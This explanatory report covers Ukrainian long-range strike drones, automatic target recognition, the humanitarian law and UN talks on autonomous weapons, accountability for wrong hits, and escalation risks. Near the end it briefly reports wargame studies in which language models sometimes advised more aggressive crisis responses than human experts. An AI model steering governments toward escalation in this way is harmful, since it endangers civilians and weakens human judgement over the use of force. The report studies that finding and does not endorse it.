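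An attacker who only needs enough hits may be able to make up for targeting errors by launching more drones, but the errors would still endanger people on the ground. In a study of Russian autonomous weapons with the news site AIN, the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, writes that the sheer number of such weapons would cancel out even a 25% error rate. At that rate, if 400 drones reach their search areas, 100 of them misidentify their targets and dive on the wrong objects. Some would be decoys or military equipment of another type, and others could be civilian trucks.

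Restricting the drone's search to a small area limits this danger at a refinery, but this is harder to do on a busy highway. Most public information about automatic recognition concerns mid-range strikes, so this new kind of error is probably a greater risk on the roads of occupied Ukraine than in Russian cities.

Russia is well placed to look for such errors because it holds the wreckage of thousands of Ukrainian drones. It would also have a strong motive to publish proof that a Ukrainian drone had selected a home as its target. To find that proof, Russian investigators would need a computer that had survived the explosion and data they could read. Ukraine's experts could read the data on the Zaporizhzhia computer only because Russia had left it unencrypted.

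## What does a person still decide, and who answers for a wrong hit?

People make nearly all the decisions in a Ukrainian deep strike, but they make them before the drone takes off. After launch, they usually can't correct a mistake or react to a change at the target. Older cruise missiles worked the same way. With automatic target recognition, the software also chooses which object to hit.

### One mission, decision by decision

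Suppose Ukraine attacks a distillation tower at a refinery 1,000 km away. A satellite photographs the refinery at noon, planners enter the tower's coordinates, and a commander approves the strike in the evening. The crew launches the drone at 10 pm. At 150 km/h it arrives at 4.40 am, 16 hours and 40 minutes after the photograph.

The table shows who makes each decision in this invented mission, and who would make it if the drone searched for its target instead. The table is pieced together from public accounts of the Raid regiment and Fire Point, and other units may divide the work differently.

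| Decision | Drone flying to coordinates | Drone with automatic target recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Planners choose the tower | Planners choose a type of object, and software picks one |
| Route | Planners | Planners |
| Launch time | Planners, though the crew can hold a drone back | The same |
| Search area | None needed | Planners |
| How sure the software must be | Not applicable | Developers or planners, before launch |
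| Corrections in flight | Software | Software |
| Abort | Nobody, unless a link works | Nobody, unless a link works or a stored rule applies |

Planners can protect civilians in ways that are no longer possible when an operator takes over for the last minute. If 500 people work near the tower by day and 50 at night, a night attack exposes 90% fewer people. Planners can also choose an approach with empty land behind the tower, in case the drone overshoots.

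### What people can't do after launch

The main loss without live video is the chance to react. A repair crew might arrive at the tower during the night, or firefighters might gather there after an earlier drone has hit. An operator watching the video could see them and turn the drone away. The operator might also notice the drone diving on the wrong building, and commanders could call off the attack if their orders changed.

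An operator can abort a strike over a link, but the link can fail. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian pilot who locked a small front-line drone onto a building and released it. The drone lost its signal on the way down and carried on, so the pilot, who had approved the target, could no longer have stopped the attack.

A longer-range target lock can lengthen the time between lock and impact. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, increased the range of its lock from 400 m to 2,000 m by summer 2025. At 100 km/h, a drone covers those distances in 14 and 72 seconds. The longer range helps the drone get through a wider belt of jamming, but it also leaves nearly a minute more for a bus to drive into view. In one of the company's tests, the drone's link to the pilot held, and the pilot twice pulled it away from a car just before impact.

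Even an operator with a working link may approve a bad choice. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, citing research by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation over one's own assessment. The problem gets worse when software proposes targets faster than a person can check them. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, University of Edinburgh professor Andrew Hoskins calls the idea of a "human in the loop" nonsensical because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI.

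That objection is strong when a person has a few seconds to approve a target marked on a screen, but weaker when a planner has days to study satellite images of a refinery. Moving decisions to the planning stage gives people more time to think, but their information is older when the drone arrives.

### How different is a cruise missile?

The Tomahawk of the 1980s also flew a stored route without an operator, corrected its position from pictures of the ground, and struck a point people had chosen in advance. Nobody could call it back, whereas operators can redirect versions that entered service in the 2000s by satellite link. A Ukrainian drone without a link is therefore more like the older missile.

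The drone is much slower, which gives the target more time to change. If relevant changes happen at random, once every T hours on average, the chance of at least one in t hours is

1 − e^(−t/T)

The table applies this to a 1,000 km flight, with the missile flying at 880 km/h. It assumes two invented rates: something happens at the refinery once every ten days that would make planners call off the attack, and a mobile missile launcher moves every six hours on average.

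| Weapon and age of the last photograph at launch | Chance of a change at the refinery | Chance that the launcher has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, 10 hours old | 7% | 94% |
| Cruise missile, 10 hours old | 5% | 84% |
| Drone, just taken | 3% | 67% |
| Cruise missile, just taken | 0.5% | 17% |

If the photograph is old, the missile's speed makes little difference. A fresh photograph helps both weapons, but a drone flying to coordinates is still poorly suited to hitting a launcher, because the flight alone takes longer than the launcher usually stays in one place.

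Two other differences matter for civilians. A Tomahawk's warhead weighs about 450 kg, several times as much as most of the drones' warheads, so it does more damage to whatever is next to the target. The drones are also far more numerous. The Unmanned Systems Forces' count for June 2026 averages about 79 deep-strike missions a day. Many of those drones would have shared a target, but planners still probably have less time to check each one than they would for a missile that costs millions of dollars.

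### What does automatic recognition add?

Automatic recognition lets an attacker hunt moving targets without a communications link. The Molfar Institute explains in its study of Russian weapons that long-range drones with neither recognition software nor a good communications network can attack only objects whose coordinates are already known.

Autonomous terminal guidance is arguably nothing new. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). People still choose the area and the type of object to attack, and they can test the software before relying on it. Recognition can also prevent some wrong hits, because a drone that must recognise a launcher before striking might reject a fire engine parked at the stored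 coordinates.

Sending a drone to find its own target is arguably a new kind of decision, because nobody has judged the particular object it hits. Planners who enter a tower's coordinates have looked at that tower, even if many hours earlier, whereas planners who send a drone to find a military truck have only described a truck. In a position paper for policymakers, ICRC (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. It adds that armed forces have generally used such weapons where there were no civilians, often under human supervision, but that these constraints are loosening.

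According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, distinguished a specific group of targets that people have identified themselves from a class of targets within which the system decides what to attack. If planners mark five oil tanks and let the software hit any of them, they have checked every target it is allowed to choose. If they let it hit any oil tank within a kilometre, those may include tanks they haven't checked, even though the drone could end up hitting the same tank.

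By this test, most refinery attacks probably involve little that is new, because planners can mark the tower or tanks they want to hit. Searching a highway for trucks to hit does involve a new kind of decision. Weapons at sea have selected targets in a similar way for decades, but a highway has far more civilian traffic that resembles the target than most stretches of ocean do.

### What the law asks of planners

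The ICRC points out that international humanitarian law applies to weapons that use AI as it does to any others. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains the main rules. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

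Under Article 57 of the treaty, planners must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

The duty to cancel an attack has little practical effect once nobody can contact the drone. The treaty doesn't ban weapons that can't be recalled, such as artillery shells. But planners who know they can't stop an attack have more reason to get a recent photograph of the target before launch. On a middle strike with a working link, the duty to choose careful methods may require them to keep an operator watching.

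A refinery is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and hitting it offers a definite military advantage. One that supplies the army with fuel probably meets this test. The argument that a refinery qualifies because its exports pay for the war is much more disputed. Planners know that Russia will shoot down most of the drones, so if the route crosses a city, they arguably have to consider harm from falling drones as well as harm at the refinery.

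Article 36 requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is difficult for recognition software because it is used in many different drones and changes often. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies sell it as separate modules that fit many kinds of drone, and that developers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its camouflage. If an update made a detector mistake 5% of lookalikes for targets instead of 1%, most of its detections in a crowded area could become false, and a legal review of the previous version would be a poor guide to the new one.

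*Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), says that states "should" review any change that significantly affects how a weapon picks its targets, but does not require them to. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group, the Stop Killer Robots campaign argued that states should negotiate a binding treaty based on the text.

### What US policy requires

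The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but it has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

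That wording doesn't require a person to approve each target or keep a link to the weapon. A commander could exercise the judgment before launch by choosing a small search area and a type of target that the software recognises reliably. The directive applies to the Pentagon, not Ukraine, but it shows that a government can require human judgment while allowing a weapon to choose its own target.

### The UN talks in 2026

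The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. These countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Much of the argument was about how to describe a person's role. At a session in March, the US rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text.

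*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines the definition in the final report that the expert group adopted on 4 September. The definition covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" a target in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A drone that can only fly to coordinates seems to fall outside this definition, because people select its target. Most deep strikes may therefore be outside the talks, however little control anyone has over the drone after launch.

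But the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on how people use it, so a drone with recognition software could count as autonomous even on a flight to fixed coordinates. Sari also warns that the definition could cover parts of a wider network, such as a separate sensor that helps find targets, and that states might then have to review those parts as weapons under Article 36.

The report lost some of its safeguards just before it was adopted. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that in the last 15 hours of negotiations, diplomats from the two countries deleted language requiring "predictable and reliable" operation.

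The Post relied on anonymous sources, but two documents support parts of its account. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that in August the draft required predictability and reliability. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September meeting, Austria complains that a few delegations, which it doesn't name, had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the report still requires human judgment and control.

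Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty anyway. The member countries met in November to decide whether to begin negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Russia had said in September that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes.

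### Who wants what, and what are Ukraine's own rules?

Ukrainian officials want more autonomous navigation and targeting because Russia has more soldiers and jams Ukraine's drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times in 2025 that Ukraine must field AI-powered drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. According to CSIS, the military's long-term aim is to automate as much as possible while people still decide whether to attack, and operators can override the software.

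Some developers build their products around that division. With NORDA's software, a pilot chooses the object on the screen and decides whether to hand over control. Its co-founder Nazar Bigun nevertheless told the Times, "I think we created the monster." The founder of X-Drone, whose software finds oil tanks without a pilot, saw a use for AI in any tactical task that a person now does.

Stop Killer Robots opposes letting software select targets at all. Its vice chair, Peter Asaro, calls that capacity "a moral line that should not be crossed". This objection would still apply if the software made fewer mistakes than people do.

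The Red Cross's August working paper proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, but the paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Software that recognises buses would not detect that change.

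A refinery is normally a civilian object that becomes a military objective through its use. The Red Cross rule would therefore appear to forbid sending a drone to find and hit oil tanks by itself, but allow the same drone to search for air-defence radars. The rule wouldn't affect an attack on a refinery's stored coordinates, because no software selects the target.

Ukraine's position is less clear. UNITED24 Media reports that the Defence Ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on using autonomous weapons. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian law and policy did not define the term.

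The reported rule seems to conflict with the ministry's June 2026 description of its middle-strike drones, in which software selects a launcher or radar and directs the drone to dive on it. Perhaps the ministry doesn't consider a drone fully autonomous if people choose the area and the type of target. The rule may also have been written for drones that shoot down other aircraft, since it uses the word "interception". Without a link to the drone, a person can't verify the target in the final stage of a deep strike. If the rule applies to deep strikes, either the check takes place during planning or the drones don't comply.

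### Can built-in limits replace an operator?

Software can enforce some decisions after people lose contact with a drone. The GGE on LAWS draft lists limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and ways for a weapon to deactivate or destroy itself. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time and area to stop or get input from an operator. Ukraine doesn't appear to have said publicly which limits its deep-strike drones have.

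A geographic limit bars a drone from attacking outside a permitted area, but the drone can check only its calculated position. Suppose it must disarm its warhead when it comes within 10 km of Estonia, and spoofing shifts its calculated position 25 km east of its true position. If it is flying west, it will follow the rule as written but disarm only when it is already 15 km inside Estonia.

A more cautious rule would take the drone's uncertainty into account and disarm the warhead when

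e ≥ d

where e is the largest likely error in its position and d is its calculated distance from the forbidden area. If the route runs 32 km from the border and the error grows by 2 m/s without a satellite fix, the drone disarms after about 4 hours and 27 minutes. This protects against drift when the signal is jammed, but not against spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may still report a small error. The drone would need its camera to expose the false position.

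A strict bound could also make a drone disarm itself while safely over Russia if a false position placed it on the wrong side of the bound. Planners may therefore be reluctant to set wide safety margins.

A time limit doesn't depend on the drone's position, as long as the drone uses its own clock rather than satellite time. An 800 km flight at 150 km/h should take 5 hours and 20 minutes. If the limit allows an extra half hour for headwinds, a lost drone can fly at most 75 km farther than planned. But it could still fly in the wrong direction and reach Estonia, which is no farther from Ukraine than some of the targets near St Petersburg.

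A narrow search area contains fewer lookalikes, but the drone will search the wrong area if it has a false position. Planners may draw a circle of 320 m around a launcher, and the drone may then search a circle of the same size 5 km away. A small circle is still safer than a large one in the wrong place, because it is likely to contain fewer civilian trucks that the software could mistake for the launcher.

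For fixed targets, a stored picture of the particular object is probably the best protection against a wrong hit. If the drone is allowed to attack only after matching the layout of one refinery, a false position should lead to a failed search. This doesn't work for a truck that could be parked anywhere.

After a failed search, the drone has to come down somewhere. Disarming the warhead makes an explosion less likely, but the drone still falls with its fuel and explosives, and it may be unable to find empty land. If it lands intact, Russia can examine its computer. Planners could avoid that by having the drone dive on its original coordinates, but that would give up the protection the search was meant to provide. None of these limits works reliably on a drone that air defences have shot down.

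### Who answers for a wrong hit?

The GGE on LAWS draft says that people and states remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. In practice, several people may have contributed to the same wrong hit.

| What went wrong | Who might have prevented it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates or photograph were out of date | Planners and the approving commander | The target file |
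| The search area contained many civilian trucks | Planners and the approving commander | The stored mission |
| The detector confused two types of object | Developers and the officials who accepted the software | Test results and the software version |
| The crew loaded the wrong plan | The launch crew | The launch record |
| Spoofing moved the drone off course | Perhaps nobody, or planners who accepted a risky route | Data from the receiver and motion sensors |

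An error by one of these people is not necessarily a crime. War crimes law mainly covers people who attack civilians deliberately or launch an attack knowing the harm will be clearly excessive. A planner who honestly misreads a photograph would usually not be guilty, and a developer whose detector makes a rare mistake would be even harder to prosecute. Commanders can be liable if they know their subordinates are committing crimes and do nothing to stop them.

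The state has a broader responsibility under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I. It answers for every breach of the treaty by its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. But if the attackers take proper precautions, an attack that kills civilians may not breach the treaty. The victims' families may then have no claim, whether a pilot, a stored plan or a detector guided the drone.

When a drone flies to coordinates, investigators can identify the people who chose and approved the target. With automatic recognition, the planner can blame the software for failing to reject a bus, and the developer can blame the planner for using it on a road full of buses. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN talks in March that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That claim is more persuasive for automatic recognition than for flight to coordinates, where it is too strong.

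Keeping records before launch would help, because the drone's own data often burn with it. The photograph, the search area, the software version and the name of the approving commander can all be kept on the ground, and would show whether the people involved took proper care. Ukraine holds these records for its own strikes, so an outside investigator who has only the wreckage may be able to work out what the drone did, but would need Ukraine's cooperation to learn who authorised it.

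## Could a stray or mistaken hit widen the war?

A stray drone could widen the war if it killed people in a NATO country or damaged something that Russia's nuclear forces depend on, but a government would still have to choose to respond with force. No stray drone has yet brought a new country into the war. The drone attacks that caused the most concern about nuclear escalation were deliberate strikes on Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and on Russian bombers in 2025.

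### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A war escalates when the fighting intensifies, for example through new weapons or new kinds of target, or when it spreads to new places.

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with an intentional act, but the actor doesn't realise that the act crosses a line that matters to the other side. In 1950, UN forces under American command advanced into North Korea. Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but China did, and the war went on for more than two years.

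The political scientist Barry Posen applied this idea to nuclear weapons in the 1980s. He argued that in a conventional war in Europe, NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt submarines in the Arctic, including some that carried nuclear missiles. Even if NATO were only trying to win the conventional war, Soviet leaders would see their warning system and means of retaliation disappearing, and might use their nuclear weapons while they still had them.

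Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody ordered. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain deliberately bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb London systematically.

Losing contact with a drone affects the three kinds very differently.

| Kind of escalation | Example | What changes if nobody can steer the drone |
|---|---|---|
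| Deliberate | Ukraine attacks something it knows Russia considers off limits | Very little, because leaders decide before launch |
| Inadvertent | Ukraine attacks a radar to protect its drones, and Russia sees preparation for a nuclear strike | Little, though nobody can recall the drone if someone notices the danger after launch |
| Accidental | A drone strays into Latvia or dives on the wrong building | A lot, because an operator might have corrected its course or aborted the attack |

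Being unable to recall a drone could also cause trouble at a ceasefire. To arrive before a truce that begins at midnight, a drone flying at 150 km/h would have to take off by 5.20 pm for a refinery 1,000 km away, and by 7.20 am for Omsk, 2,500 km away. If leaders agreed the truce at noon, drones launched towards Omsk between 7.20 am and noon would arrive after it began, and Russia could treat them as a violation.

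Threats can discourage deliberate escalation, but they don't prevent mistakes. To prevent inadvertent escalation, each side has to understand what the other fears, and governments are often reluctant to reveal this. Soviet leaders, for example, could hardly have told NATO which attacks would leave them unable to retaliate. Preventing accidents requires more reliable equipment and safer procedures, such as routing drones farther from a border.

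### A deadly stray hit in a NATO country

The closest precedent for a deadly stray drone hit involved a missile. On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine, it hit the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Early news reports, citing an American intelligence official, blamed Russia.

Within hours, President Joe Biden said it was unlikely that Russia had fired the missile. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. Zelensky disputed this. Poland considered asking for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened, but decided it didn't need them. Nobody invoked Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

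A Ukrainian drone that killed someone in Latvia would probably lead to a similar response. Latvia's government would be angry, but it supports Ukraine and would have little reason to attack Ukraine or Russia. It would more likely demand different drone routes and better air defences, as Latvians did after a drone hit an empty oil tank in May 2026.

The risk of a wider war would be greater if people believed Russia had deliberately steered the drone into NATO territory, because an accident would then look like an attack. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, an analysis from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls claims that Russia systematically takes over Ukrainian drones and redirects them into NATO territory "likely exaggerated".

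Luck has probably played only a modest part in preventing deaths in the countryside. Estonia has about 30 people per square kilometre. If an exploding drone kills everyone within 20 m, an area of about 0.0013 square kilometres, a crash at a random place would kill an average of about 0.04 people. For the six drones that fell in Estonia in 2026, the expected total is about 0.2 deaths. This rough estimate ignores that buildings protect people and that people live in clusters, but it makes six crashes without a death unsurprising.

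The same calculation gives 2.5 deaths for a crash in a city with 2,000 people per square kilometre. The drone that NATO pilots followed past Kaunas in November was therefore much more dangerous than most that crashed in fields and forests.

### Drones at nuclear power stations

On 17 September 2026 a drone hit a cooling tower at the Kursk nuclear power station in western Russia while the reactor was running. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said the damage was minor, the reactor was still at full power and radiation levels were normal, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Drone hit cooling tower on Thursday at Russian Kursk nuclear plant* (2026).

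It isn't clear who sent the drone or why it hit the tower. Turan (2026), in *IAEA says cooling tower at Russia’s Kursk Nuclear Power Plant hit*, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, did not say where the drone came from or who had reported the strike. A middle-strike drone could reach the plant from Ukraine, so the drone may have had an operator.

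In two earlier cases, Russian accounts suggest that defenders influenced where the drone came down. In August 2025 the Kursk plant said that air defences had shot down a drone, which exploded and damaged a transformer, and that one reactor had halved its output. That October, the operator of the Novovoronezh plant said a drone had hit a cooling tower after electronic countermeasures disrupted its flight. Neither account shows where the drone had been heading.

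A cooling tower contains water rather than nuclear fuel, so a hole in it would not release much radioactivity. Damage to a plant's electricity supply can be more serious, because a reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. Plants have backup generators for this reason.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in occupied Ukraine is close enough to the front for many kinds of short-range drone to reach it. Katola (2026), in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, reports that the IAEA said drones had killed a worker from the plant and another from a nearby thermal power station on 9 November. Rosatom blamed Ukraine, but the IAEA did not name an attacker. The agency listed three deaths among the nuclear plant's staff since 29 October, including one that only Russian officials had alleged.

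The most damaging drone strike on a nuclear site hit Chernobyl in February 2025, tearing a hole in the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it. Radiation levels outside stayed normal, and governments condemned the strike but took no new military action in response.

After the September strike at Kursk, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, again called for "maximum military restraint". Rosatom had a reason to play down the damage because it wanted to reassure people living near its plants. A large release of radioactivity would be much harder to play down and could reach countries outside the war. None of these incidents came close to causing such a release, so the reactions to them are poor evidence of what governments would do after a serious accident.

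### The early-warning radars

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radar stations that warn Russia of incoming ballistic missiles. The first attack, on 23 May, was at Armavir in southern Russia, where satellite images later showed damage. Three days later a drone attacked a station near Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukraine, but it was less clear whether it did any damage.

Both attacks were almost certainly intentional. Russia has only about ten modern stations of this type, so two stray drones would be very unlikely to reach two of them in four days. A working link to the drones would probably have made no difference, because an operator would have aimed at the same radars.

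A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia used the radars to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles, but a US official told the newspaper that they had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine. The US official also said Russia might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. This is close to the situation Posen described. Ukraine may have wanted only to clear a path for its drones, but Russia could have seen an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike.

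Russia's published nuclear policy already covered such an attack. Since 2020 it has allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons if an attack hits sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. In November 2024 Russia extended the policy to cases where it has reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. Nearly every large Ukrainian raid since then could arguably qualify. The policy doesn't require a nuclear response, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons.

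Damaged radars could increase the risk of nuclear war even if Russia correctly understood Ukraine's motive. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radars had detected no missiles. If the radar facing the direction of the reported attack were out of action, an officer in Petrov's position today would have less evidence to check the satellite alarm against.

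### Spider's Web and the bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four bases used by Russia's long-range aircraft, in an operation it called Spider's Web. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins. Ukraine hired Russian lorry drivers to park near the airfields, and the drivers didn't know what they were carrying. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones flew out. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

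Ukraine said the drones struck more than 40 aircraft. US officials told Reuters they estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those.

People flew these drones with live video over Russian mobile phone networks. Ukraine's security service said that when some drones lost their signal, software took over and completed the attack along a planned route. CSIS thinks software trained on pictures of Soviet aircraft, some of which survive in Ukrainian museums, probably helped the operators find weak points such as fuel tanks. CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted strike autonomously.

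The escalation risk came mainly from the choice of target. Russia uses the same types of bomber to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities and as part of its nuclear forces, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to attack them unrelated to nuclear war. But Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that the risk was "going way up" because an attacker can't know how a country will react to an attack on its nuclear forces.

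A recognition error would probably have added little to that risk. The trucks were so close to the airfields that a drone that picked the wrong object would most likely have hit another aircraft or a building on the base. The same software could do more harm if a navigation error brought a drone to a civilian airport after a 1,000 km flight.

Trump said Putin had told him Russia would have to respond. On the night of 5–6 June, Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine, and its Defence Ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But Russia had launched a similar number of drones the night before Spider's Web, so it is hard to tell how much of the later attack was retaliation.

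### A strike that kills many civilians

The drone attack on Nizhnekamsk in August 2026 killed 13 people. The deadliest comparable attack on a Russian city was probably the shelling of Belgorod on 30 December 2023, which killed 25 and which Russia blamed on Ukrainian rockets rather than long-range drones. Russia hit Kharkiv the following night, and Putin promised to intensify attacks on military targets in Ukraine. But Russia had carried out one of its largest air attacks of the war the day before the shelling, so the retaliation did not clearly exceed what it was already doing.

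Russia has few stronger conventional responses left, because it already attacks Ukrainian cities with hundreds of drones at a time. It could still use a new kind of weapon, as it did in November 2024 when it fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the city of Dnipro. Putin called this a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against targets in Russia. That response followed a deliberate change in Western policy rather than an accident.

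A deadly mistake by a drone without an operator could be harder to explain. If a drone killed 100 people in an apartment building, Ukraine could say it had aimed at a refinery, but it might have no video or flight data to support this. Russian officials would probably call the attack deliberate in any case. The explanation would matter more to Ukraine's allies, who might restrict weapons or intelligence if they thought Ukraine was attacking civilians or being careless.

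### What wargames have found

Researchers can't rerun real crises, so they study invented ones in war games. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran seven such games with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had half an hour to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed drone, and three that it had a crew of four, all of whom died.

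None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all of the other three did. If the type of aircraft lost made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly these three is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who on average preferred a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

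These results apply only loosely to one-way drones. The teams had lost a reconnaissance drone and were deciding whether to punish the country that shot it down. Ukraine expects to lose every attack drone it launches, so it has no reason to retaliate for the loss of one. The country that is hit has to respond to the damage on the ground. If people have died, its position may be closer to that of the teams whose crew was killed.

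The games do suggest why NATO jets can shoot down Ukrainian drones without causing a serious dispute with Kyiv. Lin-Greenberg also warns that leaders who can use drones instead of risking their own people may use force more often, though usually at a lower intensity, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report on one of his talks.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams played American advisers during a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first half, the researchers varied the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon and how well its crew was trained. Neither made a detectable difference to the teams' recommendations. In the second half, the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' plans then depended on whether China appeared to want escalation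 or the status quo.

This experiment is closer to the case of a mistaken hit, and it suggests that people pay more attention to the other side's apparent intentions than to a weapon's technical quality. But the players represented the country that had made the mistake, so the experiment shows how Ukraine might behave after its drone killed people in another country and doesn't show how that country would respond.

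Lamparth and colleagues also gave the game to three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which sometimes responded more aggressively than the experts. The models are now old, but researchers still can't explain such behaviour. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and answers its title's question with "We Don't Know". These findings are relevant to governments that ask AI how to respond to a crisis, but have little bearing on drone software, which doesn't choose a national strategy.

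RAND, an American research organisation, ran a 2020 wargame in which players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons, and some changed the level to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. One exploratory game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

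This finding applies poorly to deep-strike drones because they are slow and don't respond to an enemy's signals. If a Russian commander moved forces back to show restraint, a drone already heading for a refinery would keep going. People in Kyiv would have to notice the signal and stop the next launch.

### Could machines start a "flash war"?

In a flash war, one side's machines would react to the other's so quickly that people couldn't intervene. The term comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped cause American shares to lose about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. A five-second pause in trading on one exchange helped stop the fall, but no similar body can halt both sides of a war at once.

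CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the concern that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation. That would require both sides to have software that could detect an attack and order a new one, and to go through several rounds of attack and response before people understood what was happening. The table compares these requirements with a drone attack on a target 1,000 km away.

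| Step | Time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and flight | About 6 hours 40 minutes | People, before launch |
| Jamming and interception | Seconds to minutes | Air-defence crews, sometimes with automated systems |
| Search for a target near the end of the flight | Seconds to minutes | Software, if the drone has automatic recognition |
| Retaliation against another country | Hours to days | Political and military leaders |

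If Russia launched its own drones as soon as the first attack arrived, one full exchange of attacks would take more than 13 hours. A trading program can complete thousands of trades in a second. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is publicly known to have software that can order a drone attack in response to one from the other side.

The idea of machines that deter each other is a poor description of the risk from drones that take hours to arrive, though it might become relevant if countries let software launch fast missiles. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan argues that planners should prepare for such machines, whereas RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) objects that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on discussions of military AI.

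Defenders have much less time to decide whether to intercept a drone than whether to retaliate. If a radar detects a drone 20 km from a city, they have eight minutes to identify it and decide whether to shoot before it arrives. A mistake can affect countries not involved in the attack.

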